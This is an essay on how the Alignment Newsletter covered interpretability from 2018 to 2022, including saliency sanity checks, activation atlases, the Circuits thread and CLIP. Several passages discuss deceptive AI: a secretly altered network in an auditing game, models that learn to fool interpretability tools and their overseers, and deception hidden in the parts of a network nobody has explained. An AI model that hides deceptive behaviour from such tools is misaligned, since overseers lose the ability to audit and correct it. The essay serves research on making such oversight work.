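# How the Alignment Newsletter covered interpretability, 2018 to 2022

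## The newsletter and the basic tools of interpretability

The Alignment Newsletter was a digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. Rohin Shah founded it in April 2018 and wrote most of its 173 issues, the last of which came out in July 2022. It also covered interpretability research, which tries to work out the rules a neural network has learned from data by examining the network's insides. Nobody writes these rules down. They matter for alignment because a system may behave well in tests for reasons that no longer hold elsewhere, and people may not be able to identify those reasons from its behavior alone.

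In 2018 Shah was a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, he started out in program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, and moved to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in his fourth year. Shah describes his research there as being about AI systems that learn to assist a person without knowing at first what the person wants. He later joined the AI company DeepMind as a safety researcher. Interpretability was close to his field but not part of it, and his comments on it are mostly those of a well-read outsider.

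The newsletter grew out of a CHAI seminar, according to Shah's *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019). Someone there proposed that members take turns collecting new papers for one another. Shah was already doing this for his own notes, so he offered to do it for everyone. He tried the format within CHAI for just under two months, then sent the first public issue on April 9, 2018, to himself and one test recipient.

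### How an issue worked

An entry gave a paper or blog post's title, authors and summarizer, followed by a summary. Many entries then had an opinion, signed by its writer. Shah thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. He reasoned that researchers write up ideas they believe in, so papers lean positive, and that a comment from someone who did not do the work helps readers judge how much a result matters.

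Each issue opened with highlights, the items Shah most wanted other researchers to know about, and sorted the rest under topic headings. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast* reproduces issue #173, which has headings for technical alignment, field building, other progress in AI and news. Apart from the news, the issue summarizes six papers and posts, and only two of the summaries come with an opinion. All the summaries also went into a public spreadsheet, which Shah regarded as the real product, with the weekly email as its changelog. A researcher who came across a new paper could search the spreadsheet for it before deciding whether to read it. Robert Miles recorded an audio version, the Alignment Newsletter Podcast.

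After a year the newsletter had 889 subscribers. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) gives 2,443, and the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, gives over 2,600 by May 2022. Between the one-year and three-year retrospectives, the share of subscribers who opened a given issue fell from just over 50% to around 39%, but the number of opens roughly doubled, from about 450 to about 950. Shah guessed in 2019 that the technical safety, strategy and policy researchers who might have signed up numbered only 100 or 200, and he had trouble working out who the other subscribers were. Apart from one colleague's comments, he received a comment on the content only about once every three or four weeks, so he had little outside help in catching mistakes.

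Shah's public opinions were also milder than his private ones. He decided at the outset to put strong criticism only in a version of the newsletter that circulated within CHAI. His main reason was that he expected to be wrong. When he had a poor impression of a paper, he thought there was about a 90% chance that talking to its authors would improve his impression. He also worried about information cascades, in which everyone in a field picks up a belief from the same source and then treats the general agreement as further evidence for it. He accepted that the policy could leave readers with false impressions. Warm praise in the newsletter is therefore fairly good evidence that Shah liked a piece of interpretability research, but he may have had strong objections to work he didn't criticize there.

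By 2021 Shah distinguished "advertisements", which state a problem and a result so that readers can decide whether to open the paper, from "explanations", which cover the ideas behind the result in enough depth that they don't need to. He had moved toward explanations, and some topics now filled a whole issue. He also covered fewer articles per issue, because he had formed firmer views on what alignment researchers needed to know and chose papers partly by how well they fitted those views. He wrote that other researchers would likely pick quite a different set. He asked readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work, since steady progress on a known problem could be very important and still not be worth reporting to colleagues. So one can infer little about an interpretability paper's quality from its absence. Inclusion probably means more in 2021 than in 2018, when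 Shah was less selective.

### The other writers

Richard Ngo began contributing summaries on various topics in September 2018, and Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterwards to cover robustness and uncertainty. A year later, issues were coming out every other week and there was a backlog of over 100 articles, so Shah asked for more writers in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). He also wrote that as his own views hardened, he had become worse at reading other people's posts from their point of view, which bears on how far to trust his summaries. He hoped that more writers would bring in more opinions. Six people joined. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) lists eight active summarizers that September, with the option of pay, and Georg Arndt as the new publisher. This arrangement restored the weekly schedule for a time, but by April 2021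 more than half of the contributors had stopped writing summaries, and Shah was again producing most of the content.

Contributors signed with a first name. The "Robert" who signs some of the interpretability entries is Robert Kirk, then a PhD student at University College London, not Robert Miles, the voice of the podcast. The opinions under Kirk's name are his own and not necessarily Shah's. Kirk says he wrote for the newsletter mostly on interpretability and reinforcement learning (training by reward). In two posts with a small group of fellow researchers, "What is Interpretability?" and "How can Interpretability Help Alignment?", he argued that interpretability research should start from a goal, and that different plans for aligning AI call for different interpretability tools. According to MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, he completed his doctorate in January 2025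 and went on to the UK AI Security Institute.

### How much of the newsletter was about interpretability

Issue titles give a rough measure of how often the newsletter led with interpretability. In the index of issues in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), topical titles begin at #54. Of the 120 issues from #54 to #173, five (about 4%) have titles about interpretability: #111 on the hypotheses of the Circuits thread, a series of articles that analyzed an image classifier neuron by neuron; #116 on compositional explanations of neurons; #142 on understanding a network well enough to rebuild it by hand; #147 on the interpretability landscape; and #151 on how a sparse final layer makes a network easier to debug. Including #98, on finding out which training steps helped a network learn, would raise the share to 5%.

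All five fall in the 41 issues from #111 to #151, where they make up about one in eight. There are none in the 57 issues before that, unless one counts #98, or in the 22 after. Titles leave out a good deal, since an issue held several entries and its title usually named one subject. Still, interpretability seems to have been a minor theme of the newsletter, with one strong period.

### Neurons, activations and weights

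Much of the early research dealt with image classifiers, networks that take in a picture and output a label. A toy classifier, small enough to work through by hand, has all the parts that matter here. Its pictures are three by three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and it has to recognize a plus sign.

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total. Each weight is the strength of one connection, and if it is negative, a bright pixel lowers the total. In many networks, including this one, the neuron passes on zero when the total is negative. The number it passes on for a given picture is its activation.

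Suppose neuron V has a weight of 1 for each of the three pixels in the middle column and −0.5 for each of the other six. A white vertical bar down the middle of a black picture gives V an activation of 3. An all-white picture gives 3 − 3 = 0, and a horizontal bar across the middle gives 1 − 1 = 0. So V responds to a vertical bar but not to overall brightness. Neuron H has the same weights rotated 90 degrees and responds to a horizontal bar. V and H form a layer, a set of neurons that process the same input in parallel.

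The next layer has a single neuron, P, which adds the activations of V and H and subtracts 3. With a plus sign, V and H are each 2, because the two ends of the crossing bar lower each activation by 1, and P is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. With either bar alone, P is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0. P therefore detects a combination that neither V nor H can detect alone. Larger networks build complicated features (properties of the input that the network represents) from simple ones in much the same way, over many layers.

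The toy is easy to understand because its weights come with an explanation. In a real classifier, training sets the weights. A program repeatedly runs labeled pictures through the network and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The trained network may have millions of weights, and no list of what each neuron detects. A researcher can read every weight and activation exactly and still have no idea what they mean.

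### Feature visualization

Feature visualization constructs an image that strongly activates a neuron, to find out what the neuron responds to. A program starts with an image of random noise, runs it through the network, and measures the neuron's activation. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The program changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats the process, often hundreds of times. Training uses the same kind of calculation to change the network's weights, which stay fixed during feature visualization.

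For neuron V, the gradient is the list of its weights. If the starting image is nearly even gray, with every pixel near 0.5, V's total is about 0. Adding a tenth of the gradient to the image raises the middle column to 0.6 and lowers the other pixels to 0.45, which raises the total to 0.45. After ten such steps, the image is a white vertical bar down the middle of a black background. Someone who had never seen V's weights could tell from this picture what V detects.

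In a deep network with large images, the plain version of this procedure tends to fail. There are a great many ways to raise an activation, and the search usually finds fine-grained patterns that excite the neuron and look like static to a person. The program therefore has to restrain the image, and the usual statement of the problem includes a penalty:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here x is an image, and a(x) is the chosen neuron's activation on it. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, for instance the sum of the squared differences between neighboring pixels. The constant λ (lambda) sets the penalty's weight. "Argmax" means the image that makes the expression in brackets largest, and x* is that image, the finished visualization. Another common restraint is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. In effect this replaces a(x) with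 an average over many slightly moved copies, so only patterns that still activate the neuron after being moved build up.

The best picture depends on λ. With squared differences as the penalty, the full white bar has an activation of 3 and a penalty of 6, from two edges in each of three rows. At λ = 0.1 its score is 2.4, and no other picture scores higher. At λ = 1 its score is −3, which is worse than a blank gray image, and the best picture is a faint bar a quarter of a shade brighter than its surroundings. Part of what a feature visualization shows therefore comes from the choice of penalty.

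That is one reason to check the optimized image against dataset examples, the pictures from the training data that activate the neuron most. Another is that it shows only one peak. V has an activation of 2 on a plus sign, which no one would guess from the picture of a vertical bar. The omission is more serious for a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things, because the search may find one of them and miss the others. Dataset examples have the opposite weakness, since they can include things the neuron doesn't respond to. If a neuron's top pictures all show dogs on grass, it could be responding to the dog or to the grass, and an optimized image can often show which. Using both gives researchers some protection against the errors of each, though looking at only the top examples can still miss whatever activates the neuron more weakly.

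### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of a single input that supposedly mattered most to the network's output. A simple way to make one is to compute, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel were slightly brighter, and to color the pixel by the size of that change.

For the plus sign and neuron P, the sizes are 2 at the center, 0.5 on each of the four arms and 1 in each corner. The map would mark the four black corners more strongly than the arms, because brightening a corner would lower P's activation twice as fast as dimming an arm.

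## First judgements: feature visualization, saliency maps and activation atlases, 2018 to early 2020

A saliency map that highlights the black corners around a plus sign looks wrong, even though it shows the gradient correctly. A map can also look sensible but have little to do with the network. One popular method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's brightness. The corners have a brightness of 0, so they disappear from the map, leaving a plus with a value of 2 at the center and 0.5 on each arm. If someone replaced all the network's weights with random numbers, the corners would still be 0 and the map could still mark only the five white pixels, because the plus shape comes from the picture.

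### Sanity checks for saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this worry in two ways. First, they randomized a trained network's weights, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back through the whole network. They also randomized single layers. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network on them. Such a network can memorize the labels, but it has no general relationship to learn. After each change they compared the new maps with the originals, by eye and with numerical similarity measures. If a method's maps hardly change, they can't be showing what the original network learned.

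QData's slides on *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* list eight methods and three datasets, one each of photographs, handwritten digits and items of clothing. The plain gradient passed the checks, as did GradCAM, which uses the activations of a late layer to mark broad regions of the picture. Guided Backpropagation, which produces crisp outlines by discarding negative values while computing the gradient, failed because those outlines stayed nearly the same after the upper layers' weights were randomized. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation, also failed. Methods that multiply by the picture tended to keep showing its shape.

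Passing shows only that a map depends on the network. The map may still mislead a reader about what mattered. For example, the plain gradient passes, even though it is the method that marks the corners of the plus sign.

Failing a sanity check may also be weaker evidence against a method than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the tasks in the original experiments confounded the results. For example, in an image of a handwritten digit on a blank background, the strokes are the only thing in the picture, so a well-trained network and a badly trained one may both respond to them, and similar maps could be correct for both. This objection weakens the case against particular methods, but it doesn't justify trusting a map because it looks right.

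### Labeling neurons with pictures

Even a faithful saliency map shows only where in the picture the network found something, not what it found. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined several techniques to show both at once. It came out in March, a month before the newsletter's first issue, in Distill, an online journal for interactive explanations of machine learning.

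Its central idea was to label each neuron with its feature visualization. When a researcher shows the toy network a plus sign, the unlabelled output is a list of numbers, with an activation of 2 for neuron 1 and 2 for neuron 2. Labels replace that list with small pictures of a vertical bar and a horizontal bar, each sized according to its activation. They help much more in a large classifier, which has hundreds of activations for every patch of a photograph. A patch near a dog's ear might be labelled with pictures of floppy ears and fur.

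The article then applied the idea behind saliency maps to these neurons instead of to pixels. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, it estimated how much each labeled neuron raised or lowered the scores for a dog breed and a kind of cat. A reader could see where the network had detected a floppy ear and that this raised the dog breed's score.

The explanation is only as good as the labels, and the picture of a polysemantic neuron can easily mislead the reader. The method also handles one photograph at a time, so it shows little of what the network can recognize.

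### The Activation Atlas

A year later, researchers at Google and OpenAI tried to draw the whole range at once. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) studies InceptionV1, a Google image classifier. The researchers ran a very large number of pictures through the network and recorded, for a patch of each picture, the activations of all the neurons in one layer. Each record is a list of several hundred numbers. A program then placed the records on a flat map so that similar lists were close together, divided the map into a grid, and averaged the lists in each cell.

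The program then turns each average back into a picture. It does this as in feature visualization, except that it optimizes the image to produce a particular combination of activations across the layer. The result is a sheet of small pictures in which neighbors look alike, with regions for electronics, buildings, food, animal ears, plants and watery backgrounds. Bigger pictures represent more records.

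Each cell also carries the name of the class it most supports. The atlas estimates this support with a linear approximation:

s(k) = Σᵢ hᵢ · ∂z(k)/∂hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the cell's average activation for neuron i, and z(k) is the network's score for class k. The derivative is the rate at which that score rises as neuron i becomes more active. The sum of the products over all neurons is s(k), the cell's estimated support for class k. The cell's label is the class with the largest s(k).

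Averaging can produce a misleading picture. In the toy network, a vertical bar gives neurons V and H activations of 3 and 0, and a horizontal bar gives 0 and 3. The average is 1.5 and 1.5, which has the same proportions as the activations for a plus sign, 2 and 2. If both bars fell in one cell, its picture would suggest a plus that the network had never been shown. Grouping similar records first makes this less likely, but a cell can still combine things that the network distinguishes, and rare combinations can be lost in the average.

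The atlas did lead to testable predictions. When the researchers compared the cells that support "wok" with those that support "frying pan", they found noodles on the wok side. That suggested the network was relying partly on the food, so they pasted noodles into a corner of a photo of a frying pan, and the network called it a wok. In the same way, they got it to mistake a gray whale for a great white shark by adding a baseball, whose red stitching apparently resembles the shark's mouth.

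The researchers inferred a mistake from the network's internals, made a picture that should trigger it, and found that it did, which is better evidence than an attractive picture. In OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Activation Atlases*, Olah and Schubert compared such errors to problems of fairness and bias, where a system also relies on an association that people would reject. They wrote that the method had worked better than they expected and had made them more optimistic about interpreting vision models "in a strong sense". The examples support that optimism to some extent, but they are only a handful of successes. They show that an atlas can reveal a bad association, but not how many others it misses.

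### Olah's case for interpretability as a safety tool

Chris Olah, a co-author of both articles, had moved from Google to OpenAI, where he led the interpretability team, Clarity. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) explained why Olah thought this research could improve the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The essay is Hubinger's interpretation, but Olah commented that it was pretty accurate. It describes four ways the research could do this, in Olah's order of importance.

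Auditing comes first. Before releasing a system, its developers would inspect what it had learned, and if they found a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they would discard the system and try again. To measure progress, Clarity used an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then has to find the alteration with interpretability tools alone, without looking at the network's errors. Hubinger says auditing can help a lot as long as the system is not actively trying to deceive the tools. The game doesn't test auditing against a deceptive system, because the opponent is a person who makes one change and then stops.

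Machine learning researchers mostly try things and keep whatever scores well on benchmarks. Olah's next hope was that better tools would let them design systems deliberately, using an understanding of why earlier ones worked, and know more about how the new ones might fail. He also expected researchers' attitudes to change. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may see nothing wrong with a bigger pile, but once they have seen an engineer analyze a bridge's structure, they notice when nobody has done so.

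Interpretability could also be used to give feedback on how a system reaches an answer, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. Ordinary training rewards only the output, so it doesn't correct a system that gets the right answer for a bad reason. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already proposed this kind of feedback, but warned that a network might learn to look good in the interface and fool its overseers. The danger is greater here than in auditing, because training would repeatedly push the network toward whatever looks good in the tool.

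Olah's last route was microscope AI, his name for training a network to predict data, studying what it had learned, and having people act on that knowledge themselves. In Hubinger's example, people would study what Google Translate had learned about language instead of using its translations. Steven Byrnes, commenting on the essay, argued that such a system is safer because it need not consider the effects of its own outputs, which rules out manipulation. Olah agreed that microscopes would probably lose out to AI agents, which act in the world themselves, and he put more hope in the other routes.

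### Shah's response

Hubinger posted the essay on the Alignment Forum as evhub on November 1, 2019, and Shah joined the discussion in the comments. The main question there was whether a better understanding of models would also speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. Olah accepted that it might, but expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. He thought interpretability was far from competing with trial and error as a way to build stronger models, and that it would help with safety well before then.

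Shah also defended deliberate design on more general grounds. He argued that in most of science and engineering, people make things that do what they want by understanding the parts and putting them together deliberately. On this view, it is clearly good for people to understand AI better, even if AGI comes sooner. Another commenter, Raemon, replied that a little understanding might be more dangerous than none if it let people build something powerful but not make it safe. Shah gave this argument less weight because it needed more assumptions about where the field stood. He added that if it were true, researchers would pass through the dangerous stage before reaching the safe one, which would leave very little hope for alignment.

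I would put the objection differently from Raemon.

A third commenter came closer to the real difficulty, which is that explanations of today's models narrow the search for experimenters, who then find by trial and error stronger models that nobody understands yet. Whether this improves safety depends on how quickly researchers come to understand the stronger models.

In a separate online exchange around that time, Shah gave a more modest argument for interpretability, one that mainly supports auditing. He wrote that if AI improves gradually, ordinary engineering practices are likely to work, because they usually do, and interpretability tools are probably the most obvious ones to try. He added the condition that the first failure must not be fatal, since engineers achieve high reliability but not perfection. He suspected that Olah and Hubinger would not justify the research this way.

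The skeptic Shah was answering doubted that feedback on process was practical, since paying people to read through a translated network during training would cost too much. The skeptic thought interpretability was more likely to help people notice a problem than to solve alignment. Shah agreed that noticing might not be enough, because people would still have to coordinate to stop using a faulty system. He did not expect interpretability to help where competition pushed people to sacrifice their other values for productivity.

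### Would more capable systems be easier to interpret?

All of these routes depend on whether the tools will still work on much stronger systems. Olah thought they might work better, at least for a while. According to Hubinger's essay, Olah expected very simple models to be easy to understand and somewhat stronger ones to be confusing, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. He expected models' concepts to become clearer as the models improved further, until at around human level they began to shift toward concepts that are precise but alien to people.

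Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate image classifier. This is weak evidence for a curve that extends to AGI. InceptionV1 also has more layers than AlexNet but far fewer weights, so if capacity explains the difference, capacity can't just mean the number of weights.

Shah had reached a similar view separately. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed him on August 6, 2019, almost three months before Hubinger's essay appeared. About five months after the interview, Shah summarized the record of it, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, in issue #80 of the Alignment Newsletter, a special edition on four researchers who were optimistic that AI safety would be solved "by default".

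In AN #80, Shah guesses that AI systems will become more interpretable as they start to use human concepts. He thinks sufficiently intelligent systems will probably find better concepts that are alien to people, but he expects systems up to roughly ten times as intelligent as humans to use mostly understandable ones, which should make them much easier to align and oversee. For systems far beyond that level, he thinks people should hand the problem over to the systems that are ten times as intelligent. Shah calls this picture very similar to Olah's, and refers readers to AN #72 for Olah's views, but he expects the turn toward alien concepts to come later than Olah does. This difference can't be checked because there is no agreed measure of "ten times more intelligent".

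Shah says the argument is "quite weak" if progress is discontinuous, meaning that AI jumps suddenly to a much higher level. The plan needs a period in which people can learn from and delegate to strong systems they still understand, and a sudden jump could skip that period. Shah thought gradual progress much more likely. He estimated that, without extra work by people focused on the long-term future, there was around a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe. He had told AI Impacts that the chance of doom was 70% in a world with discontinuous progress, though he was very unsure of this figure. If both figures refer to the same kind of catastrophe, the chance of a discontinuity can be at most 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%.

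Even if progress is gradual, recognizable concepts do not make a system's intentions easy to find. Olah compared a fully translated network to the source code of the Linux operating system, which is readable but enormous. A system could use only familiar concepts, including the concept of an overseer, and still hide a plan among millions of harmless computations. AN #80's summary of the interview with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, describes the case that matters here, an AI that behaves well until it is in a position to stop. Shah also thought that if AGI came within 20 years and used essentially current techniques, there was a 70% chance that it would be something like a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Such a system need not be deceptive, but if it were, Hubinger's condition for auditing would fail.

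In his signed opinion in AN #80, Shah wrote that most of his optimism came from expecting warning signs that the machine learning community would not ignore, and from thinking that the arguments for AI risk had gaps. His more specific disagreements with pessimists, including the one about interpretability, added little to that optimism.

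## The Circuits thread: from three claims to a hand-built curve detector, 2020 to 2021

In March 2020, Olah's team at OpenAI published the first article of the Circuits thread, its neuron-by-neuron study of InceptionV1, in Distill. Olah had started trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018, and by the time the article came out, the team had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons. According to Distill's overview of the series, the network has around 10,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a group to study them all.

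Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened the series with three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of a neural network. They correspond to directions, and people can study them rigorously and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This is universality.

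A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. The simplest direction is a single neuron, such as V in the toy network, but the sum of V and H is also a direction. Most of the article's examples are single neurons.

The format came from the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues called their own claims speculative but thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it proved wrong.

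One of their circuits detects dogs' heads. Over several layers, InceptionV1 has one pathway for heads facing left and a mirrored one for heads facing right, and each lowers the other's activations. A later neuron responds to heads facing either way. This surprised the researchers, because ignoring the arrangement of eyes, fur and snout would have been much simpler. They also pointed out that such an account can be proved wrong, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

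The evidence for universality was only anecdotal. A couple of simple features, including curve detectors, had appeared in several image classifiers. If universality proved false, circuits research could continue, but researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope these did not change every year.

### The newsletter's first report

Issue #111 of the Alignment Newsletter made the thread a highlight in the summer of 2020. A contributor who signed as Nicholas wrote the summary and the opinion. After only three articles, Nicholas was "largely convinced" that most of what is in neural networks can be understood in this way. His or her main doubt was whether the approach would scale. Nicholas asked whether networks become easier or harder to interpret as they get more powerful, mentioned Olah's more complicated answer from AN #72, and wanted someone to measure the interpretability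 of the best vision models each year.

That verdict was generous given the evidence. The most systematic evidence, as AN #111 reports, was a catalog of all 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers, most of whose purposes the researchers could identify. Those layers contain about a tenth of the network's neurons and are the closest to the input image, where simple features are most likely. In the first layer, 85% of the neurons detect plain edges or color contrasts. The thread included a few examples from deeper layers, such as the dog heads, but no comparable survey of those layers and nothing on networks that process text.

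The summary also changed the claims slightly. AN #111 describes features as "the activation values of hidden layers", meaning the layers between input and output, and omits the idea that features correspond to directions. It also applies universality to features but not to circuits. Shah kept this wording when he returned to the thread in AN #142. Someone who read only the newsletter could easily have concluded that the thread's claims depended on single neurons, which *Zoom In* carefully avoided saying.

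### Ten neurons that detect curves

Shah wrote the summary and opinion in AN #142, in March 2021, after several more articles had come out. He thought the article on curve detectors was probably the best. It devotes about 7,000 words to 10 neurons in a fairly early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to a curve with a radius of around 60 pixels at a particular angle, and together they cover most of the circle. The researchers chose curves because they fall between edges, which nearly everyone agreed networks detect, and things like ears or cars, which many people doubted they detect.

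AN #142 lists seven kinds of evidence about what a neuron detects. Four of them need only the neuron's activations. One of these four, feature visualization, reliably produces curves, even when pushed to produce varied images.

Dataset examples also show curves, but many of the strongest ones are clocks, which could have misled the researchers. To check one of the neurons, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing its activations. Nearly all the pictures that activated it strongly contained the right kind of curve. Weaker activations were far more common and harder to interpret. Pictures with clear or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation. The researchers attributed the rest to labeling errors, faint curves and noise, which is plausible but doesn't rule out another function.

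In the synthetic examples, which were drawn for the test, simple curves raised the neurons' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average on ordinary pictures. The drawings also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes in angle or curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations. For tuning, the last method that needs only activations, the researchers rotated pictures that activated one curve detector and found that its activation fell as the next detector's rose.

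The other three kinds of evidence use circuits. Researchers can read from the weights how the network computes a feature, look at which later neurons use it, and write a replacement circuit by hand. Curve detectors feed into neurons for circles and spirals, as one would expect. Shah noted that success with these methods supports the claim about circuits as well as the one about features.

The computation starts with Gabor filters, neurons that detect an edge at a particular angle. The network combines these into rough lines, then into proper lines and small early curves, and finally into the full curve detectors. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture. The grid between an early curve detector and a later one is five by five, and when both detectors prefer the same angle, its positive weights form a curve. At each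 point along its curve, the later neuron therefore responds to a small curve that runs the same way. Early curves that face the opposite way have negative weights and lower its activation.

### Why ten neurons are easier than they sound

The ten curve detectors are nearly rotated copies of one another. The thread calls this equivariance, and it greatly reduces the work of explaining them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, express the symmetry in the weights as

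W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

Here W(a → b) is the weight from feature a to feature b, and T is a transformation such as a rotation. If both features rotate by the same angle, the grid of weights between them rotates too but is otherwise unchanged. Suppose ten early curve detectors feed ten later ones. They are connected by 100 grids of weights, but there are only ten different angles between an early detector and a later one, so a researcher who understands ten grids, one for each angle, understands them all. Shah estimated that this reduces the amount to explain in the curve detectors about 50-fold. Their circuit has around 50,000 parameters, almost all of them weights, so the reduced amount is equivalent to about 1,000.

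Besides rotated copies of features, Olah and colleagues found copies that differed in size or color. Deeper in the network, many features come in mirrored pairs, such as dog snouts facing left and right. To test their understanding, they trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified pictures very badly because nobody had tuned it, but it still learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve detectors, boundary detectors and oriented fur detectors. The researchers counted this as a successful prediction.

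They also warned that the copies may not be exact. One neuron in a family can have slightly different connections or an exception of its own, which someone who had studied only the others would miss. So part of the 50-fold saving depends on assuming that the copies are exact, which nobody has checked weight by weight.

### Setting the weights by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the most demanding of the seven tests. Olah built an artificial set of curve detectors by choosing the weights himself, and Cammarata expanded it for the article. Shah reports that the weights were set without looking at the original network. The researchers then showed both sets of neurons drawn curves of many sizes and angles, and the artificial neurons responded in roughly the same way as the natural ones.

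This is strong evidence, because a wrong theory of how to detect curves would probably have produced a detector that didn't work. But Shah mentions that the copy could not handle varied colors and textures as the original can. The researchers had recovered the main idea of the algorithm, but some of the 50,000 parameters were doing things that the copy did not reproduce. Matching the original on drawn curves also can't rule out that the original responds to something else in photographs.

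Shah wrote that the research had made "pretty incredible progress". He was still amazed by how much it helped to name neurons with their feature visualizations, an idea from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and he compared these names to informative variable names in a computer program. He also praised the authors' thoroughness, saying that they often added three more kinds of evidence after the first three had convinced him. He thought this much care was appropriate in a field where people have often been wrong about what networks do.

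Another article in the thread described high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. They seem to help find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Shah valued them as a check on the method because nobody had predicted them. Researchers who look for curves may fool themselves into finding them, but they are less likely to do this with a feature they had never thought of.

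He was more cautious about how far the results would extend. He called universality the most speculative of the three claims and said it had no direct support, although many vision networks did seem to learn the same features in their early layers. He also pointed out that large language models had billions of parameters. Even a model with one billion has 20,000 times as many as the curve circuit. He asked what equivariance would look like in language, or whether it was special to vision. Rotating a picture of a curve gives another curve, but there is no equally obvious operation on sentences. Without the 50-fold saving from equivariance, the curve circuit would have been far harder to explain.

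### CLIP and the apple labeled "iPod"

AN #142 also covered a newer and larger vision model, CLIP. OpenAI trained it on captioned pictures to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its caption. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each possible label, and CLIP picks the caption whose numbers are closest to the picture's.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) found that many of CLIP's neurons respond to the same idea in several forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and the written word "spider" in a picture. Another responds to "thank you" in several languages. CLIP can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no neuron for the city and no obvious combination of neurons, such as "California" plus "city", that represented it.

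Because CLIP responds so strongly to writing, words placed on an object or image can easily make CLIP misclassify it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, researchers taped a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. A picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times scored 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat".

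Shah disliked people describing this as an attack on the model, since it suggested that CLIP was making an elementary mistake. The test had asked for a single label to complete a caption. CLIP might well represent both the apple and the paper, and "iPod" could be the best match among the available captions. He therefore cautioned against saying that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod.

Gwern Branwen, a writer and researcher, replied in the comments with evidence that more descriptive captions greatly reduced these errors. Shah shared it in issue #143, crediting the experiments to Noa Nabeshima, and wrote that they showed CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it. They show at least that CLIP's encoding of the picture retains information about the apple, which supports his objection. However, someone who uses CLIP with short labels still gets the wrong answer,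 so the original result is not harmless.

Shah also reported a result from Stanislav Fort that none of this explained. Fort added a handwritten label with the correct answer to every picture in a standard test, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. He could then make CLIP give a wrong answer by changing the pixels imperceptibly, even with the label in place. Adding a second label restored the right answer, another pixel change made it wrong again, and so on, with the latest change determining the answer each time. Shah suggested this as a challenge for circuits research, hard enough to test the methods but perhaps not too hard for them to make progress on.

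### What the other 5% might hide

When *Zoom In* came out, Hubinger praised it on the Alignment Forum for giving other researchers definite claims to build on. A commenter there worried that researchers might become very good at explaining 95% of a network's weights but miss something important in the remaining 5%, such as deception or a mesa-optimizer.

Another commenter proposed that researchers rebuild the part they understood as a separate program and test how much worse it performed than the original. A large drop would show that they had understood less than they thought, but a small drop would be less informative, because a behavior that appears on one input in a million barely affects average performance.

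Hubinger replied that something as big as deception was unlikely to end up in the unexplained part unless the system was deliberately hiding it. He therefore thought partial transparency might be enough if developers used it early, during training, to enforce some simple condition that rules out deception. The system would then never become deceptive, so it would never begin to hide anything. He acknowledged that a network might learn to pass the tools' checks without meeting the condition, but expected this to be easier to deal with than active concealment.

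The commenter replied that networks obscure things unintentionally. Research on adversarial examples, pictures with tiny changes that make a classifier fail, suggests that classifiers use real patterns in the data that people can't recognize. The commenter granted that the open question was whether this also happens with "really big stuff", but thought it could. For example, a network that reads a sequence step by step might track its place in a procedure in a way that strongly affects its behavior but is very hard to unravel.

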